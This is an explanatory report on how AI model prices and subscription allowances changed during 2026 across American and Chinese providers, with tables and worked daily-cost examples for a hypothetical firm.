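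Gemini 3.6 Flash launched with an output price 17% lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash's. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini Flash prices as 3.6 uses 17% fewer output tokens* (2026) reports that the new model also uses 17% fewer output tokens. If it does the same work with those fewer tokens, the two reductions together cut spending on output by about 31%.

On the same day, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model priced at $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cost $0.25 and $1.50, so the input price rose 20% and the output price 67%. The headlines about falling Flash prices did not mention this increase. Google kept the older model on sale, so customers could avoid the higher prices by continuing to use it.

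On 1 July, Google also began charging 10% more for some models when customers wanted their data processed in a particular region. Anthropic applies the same surcharge to work that must stay in the United States.

On 8 October Google (2026) retired Gemini 3.5 Flash from its developer service and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If it billed these requests at the newer model's rates, customers who never updated their software received a further price cut of 50% on input and 58% on output. They would lose part of that saving in January, when the promotion ends.

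### Gemini 4

Gemini 4 Argon became generally available to developers on 13 October, and Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, at first for selected users. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists both at $2/$10 until 30 November and $4/$20 from 1 December. The promotional prices match those of GPT-6.1 Sol, including $0.10 for cached input, and the regular prices match those of Claude Opus 5.5.

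Google gave the discount on its cloud platform as a credit for half of what a customer had spent. This is slightly less useful than a lower price because the customer pays the full price first.

Neither model has a direct predecessor. The nearest is Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $2/$12 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Argon's promotional price was the same for input and slightly lower for output, while its regular price was double for input and two thirds higher for output. For longer prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $4/$18, only slightly less than Argon's regular price. If the promotion ended on schedule, the firm's daily bill for Argon rose from $7.50 to $15 on 1 December. The same work cost $9 on Gemini 3.1 Pro with short prompts.

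Google priced two other Gemini 4 models without a promotion. Neon, released on 18 November, costs $3/$15, a quarter less than the regular price of Argon and Carbon. Hydrogen costs $1.50/$7.50, the same price the Flash models are due to return to in January.

For all four Gemini 4 models, cached input costs 5% of the normal input price, down from 10% for the Flash models. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar changes in September, with Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Comparisons of input and output prices alone don't reflect these reductions. However, Google plans to charge 1.25 times the input price to write text to the cache for Neon and Hydrogen from 12 January 2027, much as OpenAI has done since GPT-5.6.

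### xAI and Meta

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, was charging $2/$6 for Grok 4.7 on 22 September, according to the price comparison that Franzen published that day. The price doubled to $4/$12 for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens. With shorter prompts, Grok 4.7 cost the same as Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol for input and 40% less for output. Whether this was a cut depends on what xAI had charged for Grok 4.5, and that price is unconfirmed. Grok 4.7 is therefore evidence of a low price in September but not of a falling one.

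Meta charged $1.25/$4.25 for Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2, and did not cut the price when it released version 1.3 on 2 September. The output price was less than half of Sonnet 5's from the start.

Meta also had a "contributor" price for Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 of $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, which were 92% and 95% below the standard prices. Customers had to agree to share data with Meta to get it. A law firm or hospital would find that hard to accept, so the contributor price should not count as a general price cut. Google makes a similar exchange on a smaller scale. It lets developers use its Flash models for free, within limits, and uses what they send to improve its products.

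Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October and had added the low-cost Muse Ember by 9 November. Their API prices are unconfirmed, but both were new tiers, so these were launch prices rather than cuts to existing prices.

### Sorting the price changes

The press often counted all of these moves as price cuts. Park's headline, for example, described three companies cutting prices in 72 hours at the start of September. Anthropic lowered its price for cached input on a new model, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same promotional price as Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Meta did not change Muse Spark's price.

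The table sorts the four companies' moves by what happened to the price. Percentages are changes in input / output price unless otherwise noted.

| Kind of move | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a model already on sale | None | Gemini 3.6 Flash: −50% / −50%, until 31 December | None known | None known |
| Cut through a cheaper successor | Fable 5.1: cached input only, −75%; Opus 5.5: −20% / −20%; Fable 5.2: −20% / −20% | Gemini 3.6 Flash at launch: 0% / −17% | None known | Unconfirmed for Grok 4.7 |
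| Cancelled rise | Sonnet 5: +50% / +50%, due 1 September | None | None known | None known |
| Low launch price | Sonnet 5: $2/$10, about 13% below Sonnet 4.6 for the same text | Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, until 31 December; Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, until 30 November | Muse Spark; unconfirmed for Muse Wonder and Muse Ember | Grok 4.7, unless it replaced a more expensive model |
| Increase | None for an existing tier; Fable 5 added a tier at twice the Opus price | Gemini 3.5 Flash: +200% / +200%; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: +20% / +67%; Argon and Carbon: +100% / +100%, due 1 December; Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash: +100% / +100%, due 1 January 2027 | None known | None known |
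| No change | Opus 5; Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 | None known |

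## Subscription prices and usage allowances

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did not lower any monthly subscription fee in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had cut the price of its Team plan in January, more than five months before Kimi K3 appeared. OpenAI said in July and again in August that its subscription prices were staying the same.

The usage allowance did change. This is the amount of work a subscriber can do before the provider makes them wait or charges extra. Both companies usually set a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. Subscribers who keep reaching these limits benefit as much from a larger allowance as from a price cut, but other subscribers gain nothing from it.

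### How far an OpenAI allowance went

When OpenAI cut the API prices of Luna and Terra on 30 July, it did not change the size of subscribers' allowances. However, work with the two models began to use fewer credits, the units in which OpenAI measures use of Codex and of ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks.

For business customers, OpenAI publishes the number of credits that each model uses per million tokens. For Sol, Terra and Luna, this number is 25 times the API price in dollars, so after the cut Luna used 5 credits per million input tokens and 30 per million output tokens. Older models had the same ratio in June, according to the blog post *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026), so Luna's rates before the cut were probably 25 credits for input and 150 for output.

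The firm in the earlier examples uses 1 million new input tokens, 5 million cached ones and half a million output tokens a day. On Luna, before the cut, this came to:

*(1 × 25) + (5 × 2.5) + (0.5 × 150) = 112.5 credits*

After the cut, it came to:

*(1 × 5) + (5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 30) = 22.5 credits*

Suppose the firm's subscriptions include 1,125 credits, an invented figure. The table shows how many days of work those credits cover. The last column assumes that the firm has switched to the newest model in each tier and that its allowance has not changed.

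| Model | Late June | From 30 July | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10 days | 50 days | 112.5 days |
| Terra | 4 days | 5 days | 12 days |
| Sol | 2 days | 2 days | 6 days |

Sol's August discount is missing from the table because it did not apply to plan allowances, so subscribers who stayed within their limits did not benefit. Outlook Business reported that the discount would extend to credits for Codex and ChatGPT Work, but it applied only to credits that customers buy on top of their plan. With the discount, the firm could run Sol on 1,125 of these purchased credits for 2.8 days instead of 2.

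Fast mode costs twice the standard rate in money or purchased credits, but OpenAI deducts it from a subscription's included allowance at two and a half times the standard rate. However, people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account don't pay the API's surcharge for very long prompts.

### OpenAI's new plans and the cancelled cut

In April OpenAI introduced a $100 Pro plan, the same price as Anthropic's Max. The Next Web (2026) reported that it came with five times the Codex usage of the cheaper Plus plan, while the existing $200 plan came with twenty times. Users who needed no more than five times the Plus allowance could save $100 a month by choosing the new plan over the $200 one, but they paid twice as much per unit of usage.

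Constantin (2026) reported in *'A new renaissance of creativity'* that on 29 September OpenAI added a $500 plan and announced that it would halve the Codex and Work usage in the $200 plan from 30 October. This would have doubled the price per unit of work for subscribers who used their whole allowance.

After subscribers complained, OpenAI dropped its plan to reduce ChatGPT usage limits just before it was due to take effect. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the company was instead doubling the limits on all three Pro plans and on Business Premium. KIberblick's *OpenAI zieht nach* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that the $200 plan had two allowances and that OpenAI doubled only the lower one. Many $200 subscribers had the higher allowance, which did not change. The Plus allowance did not change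 either.

In December OpenAI was due to combine the allowances for ChatGPT, Work and Codex on its Plus, Pro and Business plans. Until then, a long coding session did not reduce a subscriber's chat allowance. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI exempted its quick "Instant" replies but did not disclose the size of the combined allowance. The change could therefore raise or lower the total usage subscribers get.

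### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic cut its Team plan prices in January 2026. Its *Updates to Claude Team* (2026) lists a standard seat at $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and a premium seat at $125, or $100 with annual billing. The announcement omits the old prices. AI Price Tracker, a weak source, gives the old price of a standard seat as $30 a month, or $25 with annual billing, which would make the cut 17% for monthly billing and 20% for annual. Anthropic was still charging the January prices in November, according to its *What is the Team plan?*.

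For individuals, Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the two larger plans cost $100 and $200, as they did in April 2025. At the end of October, Anthropic renamed the larger plans Max and Ultra. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that fees and weekly limits stayed the same, but verified Ultra subscribers no longer had a five-hour limit. Max's weekly limit is five times Pro's, and Ultra's is ten times Pro's, in proportion to the fees.

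Claude Code subscribers got more usage for their money for part of the year. In May Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on paid plans. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increase to new computing capacity. From 13 May Anthropic also raised the weekly limits by 50% as a temporary promotion. Its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* gives 31 August as the end date, after which the weekly allowance would fall by a third.

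Anthropic raised usage limits for its chat product, Claude Code and the API when it released Sonnet 5. It is unclear how much more work the higher limits allowed. If Anthropic counts usage in tokens, subscribers needed a limit about 30% higher to do the same work as before, because the model's new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens.

One change clearly reduced what the $20 Pro subscription included. Pro subscribers could at first spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. In July Anthropic ended this for Pro and standard Team seats, while Max subscribers kept their access. To soften the change, Anthropic offered $100 in credits, enough at Fable 5's list price for two and a half days of the firm's work in the earlier examples.

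### Free API credits

In October Anthropic began giving Max and Team subscribers a monthly credit for the API. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists a $100 credit for the $100 plan and a $200 credit for the $200 plan. A developer who has the $100 Max plan and uses $100 of API services a month now pays $100 in total instead of $200. Subscribers who only chat with Claude don't benefit. The credit expires each month, and subscribers can't use it for ordinary sessions in Claude Code.

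Teams get a credit of $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500. A company with 150 standard seats, billed monthly, pays $3,750 and gets $500 in credit, or 13% of what it pays.

About three weeks later, OpenAI offered credits equal to the monthly fee on its Pro plans, up to $500. KIberblick treats this as a response to Anthropic's offer.

### Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese coding plans

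Google added credits to its AI Pro and AI Ultra subscriptions that customers can spend in Antigravity, its coding tool, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Google AI Ultra changed limits?*. In another thread, *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, users complained that Google had changed the description of Ultra from "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits". If they are right, Google tightened the limits on its most expensive plan. The posts are undated, but the first thread mentions Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

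Any changes to Google, xAI or Meta subscription fees in 2026 are unconfirmed, as are the current prices of Zhipu AI's and Moonshot's monthly coding plans. The two Chinese companies' API prices are a poor guide to the value of their plans, which depends on the usage allowance as well as the fee. It is therefore unclear whether a Chinese coding plan costs less than Claude Pro for the same amount of work.

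### From fixed fees to billing by use

With a fixed fee, a company pays the same for an employee who asks two questions a week as for one who runs agents all day. If the allowance is generous enough, the provider loses money on the heavy user and makes it back on the light one. Billing by use ends this arrangement, so a heavy user's bill can rise even while list prices are falling.

Suppose a firm pays a fixed $100 a month for each developer. One developer's usage comes to $8 a day at API prices, or $160 over twenty working days. If the provider switches the firm to billing by use, that developer costs 60% more. A 20% cut in all list prices lowers the bill to $128, still above the old fee. A colleague with a tenth of the usage would then cost $12.80, so a firm with mostly light users saves money. OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month and warns that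 it varies a lot.

OpenAI's contracts with large companies show the same effect within ordinary chat. Under the older credit system, a message to GPT-6 Sol costs 10 credits, or 40 cents at 25 credits to the dollar, however long the model reasons. Under the newer contracts, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A short question with 1,000 tokens each of input and output costs 1.2 cents, while a request with 150,000 tokens of documents and 20,000 tokens of reasoning and reply costs 50 cents. The newer contracts also charge for Instant replies, which are unlimited under the credit system.

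Anthropic tried to introduce something similar for individual subscribers and small teams. In May it announced that, from 15 June, programmatic use, in which a customer's own software runs Claude without a person typing, would no longer count against the subscription allowance. Subscribers would instead get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, with usage charged at API prices. The Decoder called the existing limits "heavily subsidized" and wrote that the credit would almost certainly not cover what heavy users had been getting. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted one user who called the change "a downgrade dressed up as a feature". It also reported that GitHub was moving its coding assistant, Copilot, to a credit system on 1 June.

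Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to take effect, about a month before Kimi K3's release. An update of 7 October to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that programmatic use still counts against the ordinary allowance when subscribers sign in with their plan. As with Sonnet 5, Anthropic withdrew an increase before anyone had paid it.

Anthropic subscribers who exceed their limits can buy usage credits, which pay for further use at standard API rates. The cheaper Opus and Fable models of the autumn therefore lowered the cost of that extra use, although monthly fees stayed the same.

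## Published prices of the Chinese models

At the start of August 2026, a million output tokens cost $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 on Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and $0.28 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Kimi K3 cost 54 times as much as V4 Flash, a wider gap than in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range, where Sol's output price was 25 times Luna's. Some Chinese prices were rising. Moonshot charged more than three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its earlier K2.6, and DeepSeek more than doubled its output prices less than three weeks after OpenAI cut Luna's.

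### Nine models in eleven weeks

ifeng's *70天超10款模型* (2026), an article on the Phoenix portal, lists ten models that Chinese companies released between 1 June and 14 August. One of them, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, generates video. The table shows the other nine, with prices for prompts of ordinary length.

| Released (2026) | Model | Developer | Open weights? | Launch price | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
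| 1 June | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Yes, with limits on commercial use | $0.30/$1.20, promotional | Same price, now permanent |
| 12 June | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | Yes | $1.40/$4.40 | None known |
| 30 June | LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | Yes | $0.30/$1.20 | None known |
| 6 July | Hy3 | Tencent | Yes | About $0.15/$0.59 | None known |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Yes | $3/$15 | None; cheaper successor in October |
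| 31 July | V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | Yes | $0.14/$0.28 | 17 August: $0.22/$0.66 off-peak, $0.44/$1.32 peak; replaced in September |
| 2 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Yes, text only | $2/$6 | None known; cheaper successor in November |
| 13 August | V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | Yes | $0.435/$0.87 | 17 August: $0.66/$1.98 off-peak, $1.32/$3.96 peak |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | Yes | $1.40/$4.40 | None known |

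The prices of Kimi K3 and the DeepSeek models come from the developers' own pages. The prices of GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 come from two price-tracking sites, gentic.news' *GLM-5.2* (2026) and LLM Reference (2026). Tencent priced Hy3 at 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, according to The Standard's *Tencent's Hunyuan releases Hy3, available on WorkBuddy and more*. The dollar figures for Hy3 assume about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

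The firm in the earlier examples would have paid $0.93 a day for LongCat-2.0, $1.20 for MiniMax M3, $4.90 for GLM-5.3, $6.25 for Qwen3.8-Max and $12 for Kimi K3. In mid-August it would have paid $0.90 for OpenAI's Luna, $8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $9 for OpenAI's Terra. Most of the Chinese models were cheaper than the American mid-tier models, but Kimi K3 was more expensive, and Luna cost slightly less than LongCat-2.0.

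Zhipu AI kept the same price when it replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. LLM Reference's *GLM-5.3 on Z.ai* (2026) lists GLM-5.3 at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, with cached input at $0.26. According to APIYI (2026), a company that resells access to many developers' models, GLM-5.3 has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 therefore probably costs Zhipu AI about as much to run as GLM-5.2 did. In August, Zhipu AI released a much cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at $0.15 for input.

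Tencent charged less for Hy3 than for the preview version it had released in April. Caixin's *Tencent Launches Final Hunyuan 3 Model With Free AI-Agent Feature* (2026) reported that the company had "slashed" its fees for developers. The preview's prices started at about $0.18 for input and $0.06 for cached input, so the cuts were about 18% and 38%, respectively.

Alibaba's prices depend on where it processes the customer's requests. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists Qwen3.8-Max and the older Qwen3.7-Max at the same price in mainland China, 12 yuan for input and 36 yuan for output. For international customers using Singapore, the newer model costs 20% less than the older one, at $2 for input and $6 for output instead of $2.50 and $7.50. That is still 25% more than Qwen3.8-Max costs in mainland China. American customers can pay the mainland price if they let Alibaba process their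 requests in any region, or 25% more to keep processing in the United States.

### The price war inside China

*AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), published on 16 June in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, describes a price war among Chinese AI companies. The smartphone and car maker Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99% in late May, at about the same time as DeepSeek's 75% cut to V4-Pro. In June, Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%, and MiniMax halved the price of M3. Alibaba offered 50% off Qwen3.7-Max during the "618" sales, an annual shopping event in China. ByteDance released a video model at half the price of the standard version.

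Analysts gave Jiang two reasons: models were becoming cheaper to run and more alike. Customers have little reason to pay extra when several companies sell models of similar ability.

As in the American coverage, the price changes took several forms. Xiaomi and DeepSeek cut the prices of existing models, Alibaba ran a sale, and ByteDance launched a cheaper model alongside an existing one. MiniMax's discount began as a launch offer. APIYI's *MiniMax M3 launch* (2026) gave its end date as 8 June, but when Jiang's article appeared eight days later, MiniMax was again charging half price. Puter's *MiniMax API Pricing* (2026) found the label "Permanent 50% off" on the company's price list in November. Customers therefore paid the full $0.60/$2.40 for about a week at most, except on prompts of more than 512,000 tokens, which MiniMax still charges at that rate.

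By the middle of August, two of the best-known Chinese developers had moved in the other direction.

### Moonshot's increases

Moonshot had been raising its prices since the spring. In *Kimi K2.6 Pricing*, Super Jarvis (2026) compared Moonshot's price pages in April and found that K2.6 cost $0.95 for input and $4 for output, up from $0.60 and $3 for K2.5. Kimi K3 followed on 16 July at $3 for input and $15 for output, with cached input at $0.30, according to Moonshot's own guide (Kimi, 2026). Input and output prices both rose fivefold from K2.5 to K3, in about six months.

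The firm's daily bill would have risen from $3.75 on K2.6 to $12 on K3. On the day K3 came out, the same work cost $11.25 on OpenAI's Terra, two weeks before OpenAI cut Terra's price.

Kimi K3 is a much larger model than K2.6, and Moonshot marketed it as a rival to the American flagship models. Customers could also stay on K2.6, just as OpenAI's customers could stay on GPT-5.4 in April. However, Kimi's *Model Pricing* shows that Moonshot closed the K2 models to new customers on 31 October and plans to retire them by the end of December.

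### DeepSeek's peak-hour prices

DeepSeek launched its V4 models on 23 April at $0.14/$0.28 for Flash and $1.74/$3.48 for Pro, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. On 22 May it cut the price of Pro by 75%. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) recorded the cut as permanent, but it lasted twelve weeks.

On 13 August DeepSeek (2026) announced peak and off-peak prices for both models, starting at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. Off-peak prices were 50% lower than peak prices but still well above the old prices, which DeepSeek had charged at all hours. The next table compares the old prices with the new ones in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

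| Price per million tokens | Until 16 August | Off-peak, from 17 August | Peak, from 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, input | $0.14 | $0.22 (+57%) | $0.44 (+214%) |
| V4 Flash, cached input | $0.0028 | $0.007 (+150%) | $0.014 (+400%) |
| V4 Flash, output | $0.28 | $0.66 (+136%) | $1.32 (+371%) |
| V4 Pro, input | $0.435 | $0.66 (+52%) | $1.32 (+203%) |
| V4 Pro, cached input | $0.003625 | $0.022 (+507%) | $0.044 (+1,114%) |
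| V4 Pro, output | $0.87 | $1.98 (+128%) | $3.96 (+355%) |

DeepSeek raised its prices more than its earlier notices had implied. According to karozieminski, DeepSeek's documentation had said that peak prices would be twice the "regular prices", which suggested that prices outside peak hours would not change. DeepSeek instead raised the regular prices and then doubled them at peak times. It limited the peak prices to weekdays, although the earlier notice had said they would apply daily.

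For V4 Pro, the increase reversed part of the May cut. Off-peak, the model still cost 62% less for input and 43% less for output than in April. At peak times, its output price was 14% higher than in April. V4 Flash's price had never been cut, so its new prices were above its launch price at all hours.

Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. In New York in August, those were 9 p.m. to midnight and 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., so an American company that used DeepSeek only during office hours never paid the peak price. In London, the second period ran from 7 a.m. to 11 a.m. and covered much of the working morning. A customer who used it steadily around the clock paid on average 21% more than the off-peak price.

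Customers who bought through a reseller did not necessarily get the lower off-peak price. One reseller, APIYI, announced in *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026) that it would charge the peak price all day.

The change also affected the comparison with OpenAI's Luna, which cost $0.20/$1.20 in late August. In off-peak hours, V4 Flash cost slightly more than Luna for input and 45% less for output. During peak hours, it cost more for both. A month earlier, before OpenAI's cut, Luna had cost seven times as much as V4 Flash for input and 21 times as much for output.

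### How open weights limit prices

A company that hosts an open-weight model pays for computers, electricity and staff, but does not have to recover the cost of training the model. It can therefore charge less than the developer, as long as the price covers its own costs. Competition from these hosts limits how far the developer can raise its price, because customers can switch to another host, usually with few changes to their software.

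DeepSeek's V4 Flash is a clear example. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731* offers the version released on 31 July at three prices, depending on how long the customer is willing to wait:

| Seller and service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, until 16 August | $0.14 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak, from 17 August | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| DeepSeek, peak, from 17 August | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| Doubleword, immediate reply | $0.09 | $0.18 |
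| Doubleword, delayed reply | $0.07 | $0.14 |
| Doubleword, overnight | $0.05 | $0.09 |

For an immediate reply, Doubleword charges 36% less than DeepSeek's old price, and 59% less for input and 73% less for output than DeepSeek's off-peak price from 17 August. However, Doubleword mainly sells delayed processing and warns on another model's page that immediate replies are in limited supply. DeepSeek's very low price for cached input may also matter more to an agent than a lower price for new input.

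Other hosts did not undercut the developer. For GLM-5.2, AI Stats lists AtlasCloud and Cloudflare at Zhipu AI's price of $1.40/$4.40 and Baseten slightly higher, at $1.50/$4.50. One possible reason is that Zhipu AI's price was already close to the cost of running the model. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) argues that an open model needs as much computing as a closed one of similar size, so open weights reduce the seller's profit margin but not the cost of running the model. Customers may also pay the same price, or a little more, for a host that is faster, more reliable or located in their own country.

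Hosting Qwen3.8-Max requires enough hardware to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. In *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, DeepLearning.AI expected few teams to run the model themselves and thought most customers would benefit through competition among hosting companies.

Licences can weaken that competition. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and Tencent (2026) released Hy3 under Apache 2.0, both of which let companies sell access to the model without asking the developer. Hosting services and coding assistants that earn more than $50 million a year from Qwen3.8-Max need a separate licence from Alibaba, and the downloadable version cannot process images or the longest prompts. MiniMax's licence is stricter. Puter reports that commercial use of MiniMax's models requires either the company's own API or a separate agreement, so a host cannot download M3 and offer it for less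 without MiniMax's consent.

Open weights also let hosts keep selling older versions. When DeepSeek's higher prices took effect, APIYI still offered the April versions of V4 Flash and V4 Pro through BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud service. The older Flash was cheaper there for input and output but cost more for cached input.

### From September to December

DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash on 10 September. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the off-peak price as 1 yuan for input, 4 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cached input. Tencent's Hy3 has the same input and output prices but a far higher cached-input price. Yotta Labs (2026) lists V4.1 Flash's dollar prices as $0.15 for input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input. All three rates double at peak times.

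Input was 32% cheaper than at V4 Flash's off-peak prices in August, cached input 57% cheaper and output 9% cheaper. DeepSeek (2026) attributed the lower prices to a more efficient design. The model uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to process each token of input and 16 billion to write each token of output. It also needs a quarter as much fast memory to store text it has already processed. The price cuts fit this explanation, since they were largest for cached input and smallest for output.

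V4.1 Flash's output price was still more than double the $0.28 V4 Flash cost at the start of August. Newspapers, however, compared it with rival models. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026), a Bloomberg story, said DeepSeek was charging as little as a fraction of a cent per million tokens, which is true only of cached input. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu AI fell more than 8% that day, so investors evidently expected the new model to hurt other Chinese developers.

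DeepSeek had also planned to send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September and charge the lower Flash prices. This would have cut V4 Pro customers' off-peak prices by 77% for input and 70% for output. Yotta Labs found that DeepSeek cancelled the change before it took effect, although some reports treated it as settled. Solvimon still listed V4 Pro at its August prices on 25 November.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October at $2/$10, a third less than K3, and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. According to Solvimon, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same list price. OpenAI had charged that price for GPT-6 Sol since September. Moonshot kept K3 on sale at $3/$15 and added a faster version of K3.1 Pro at $4/$20. It charges the normal input price to store text in its cache for five minutes, and twice that price to store it for an hour.

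If Moonshot retires K2.6 on schedule, customers still using it who switch to K3.1 Pro, the cheaper flagship, will pay 111% more for input and 150% more for output. The firm's daily bill would rise from $3.75 to $8.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights. In mainland China it costs 10 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output, 17% less than Qwen3.8-Max. The reseller CometAPI lists the input price as $1.50 before its own discount. Alibaba charges three times as much for output as for input, so the full dollar price is $1.50/$4.50, 25% below Qwen3.8-Max's. MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on 19 October at $0.15/$0.60, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash.

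The last table shows the same firm's daily bill if it always switched to the developer's newest model in each row. Alibaba's figures use international prices without the June sale, and the Qwen4-Max figure assumes cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price.

| What the firm uses | Late June | Late August | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's flagship | $3.75 (K2.6) | $12.00 (K3) | $8.00 (K3.1 Pro) |
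| Alibaba's flagship | $7.50 (Qwen3.7-Max) | $6.25 (Qwen3.8-Max) | $4.50 (Qwen4-Max) |
| DeepSeek Pro, off-peak | $0.89 (V4) | $1.76 (V4) | $1.76 (V4) |
| DeepSeek Pro, peak | $0.89 (V4) | $3.52 (V4) | $3.52 (V4) |
| DeepSeek Flash, off-peak | $0.29 (V4) | $0.59 (V4) | $0.47 (V4.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash, peak | $0.29 (V4) | $1.17 (V4) | $0.93 (V4.1) |

Over the same five months, the firm's bill for OpenAI's cheapest model fell from $4.50 to $0.40. For this work, Luna cost about fifteen times as much as V4 Flash in June, but by late November GPT-6 Luna cost less than V4.1 Flash, even at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. DeepSeek remained slightly cheaper for agents that reread a lot of text. The input for the twenty-step agent described earlier cost about 0.71 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and 0.78 cents on GPT-6 Luna.

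## What the same job costs on US and Chinese models

In early August 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Flash had a lower list price than OpenAI's Luna, Kimi K3 was cheaper than OpenAI's Sol, and GLM-5.2 was cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5. By late September, Luna was cheaper than DeepSeek's Flash model and Sol was cheaper than Kimi K3. Costs measured in tests don't follow the price lists closely. In July, Kimi K3 cost nearly as much per task as Sol, and Luna cost less than GLM-5.2 even before OpenAI cut Luna's price.

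### One fixed job at list prices

Suppose a firm sends a model 100,000 tokens of contracts, none of them cached, and gets back 20,000 tokens of analysis. At Luna's launch price, this job costs:

*(0.1 × $1) + (0.02 × $6) = $0.22*

The table shows the same sum for the three pairs of models.

| Model | 29 July | Early August | Late August | Late September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $0.22 | $0.044 | $0.044 | $0.020 (GPT-6) |
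| DeepSeek Flash, off-peak | $0.020 | $0.020 | $0.035 | $0.027 (V4.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash, peak | $0.020 | $0.020 | $0.070 | $0.054 (V4.1) |
| OpenAI Sol | $1.10 | $1.10 | $0.80 | $0.40 (GPT-6) |
| Kimi K3 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Zhipu AI GLM | $0.23 (5.2) | $0.23 (5.2) | $0.23 (5.3) | $0.23 (5.3) |

On 29 July the job cost eleven times as much on Luna as on V4 Flash. After Luna's price cut the next day, it cost just over twice as much. After DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August, Luna was cheaper than V4 Flash at peak times and slightly more expensive off-peak. GPT-6 Luna then undercut V4.1 Flash by 26% off-peak and 63% at peak times.

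Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash would do the job for $0.0196, a fraction of a cent less than GPT-6 Luna. The price table that Franzen published on 22 September lists the Xiaomi model at $0.14/$0.28.

Even after its August discount, Sol cost a third more than Kimi K3 for the same job. GPT-6 Sol then did the job for a third less than Kimi K3. In October, Moonshot matched OpenAI's price with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

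The gap between Sonnet 5 and the GLM models did not change. GLM was 43% cheaper for this job, less than the 56% difference in output prices, because the input prices are closer. The actual difference is somewhat larger for English text because Sonnet 5's tokenizer splits it into more tokens. Meta's Muse Spark was cheaper than either, at $0.21.

### Why the cheaper model can cost more

The fixed job uses the same number of tokens for every model, but models often need very different numbers. Kimi K3's list price is 50% higher than Sonnet 5's for input, cached input and output. But in July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on many AI models, measured an average cost of $0.94 per task on Kimi K3. A week later, the company's *Opus 5* (2026) reported $1.53 for Sonnet 5 with its longest reasoning setting. To cost that much more at lower token prices, Sonnet 5 must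 have used roughly 2.4 times as many tokens as Kimi K3.

Models also succeed at different rates. If a model fails half of its tasks, the firm pays for two attempts, on average, to get one usable result, and someone has to check the results for failures.

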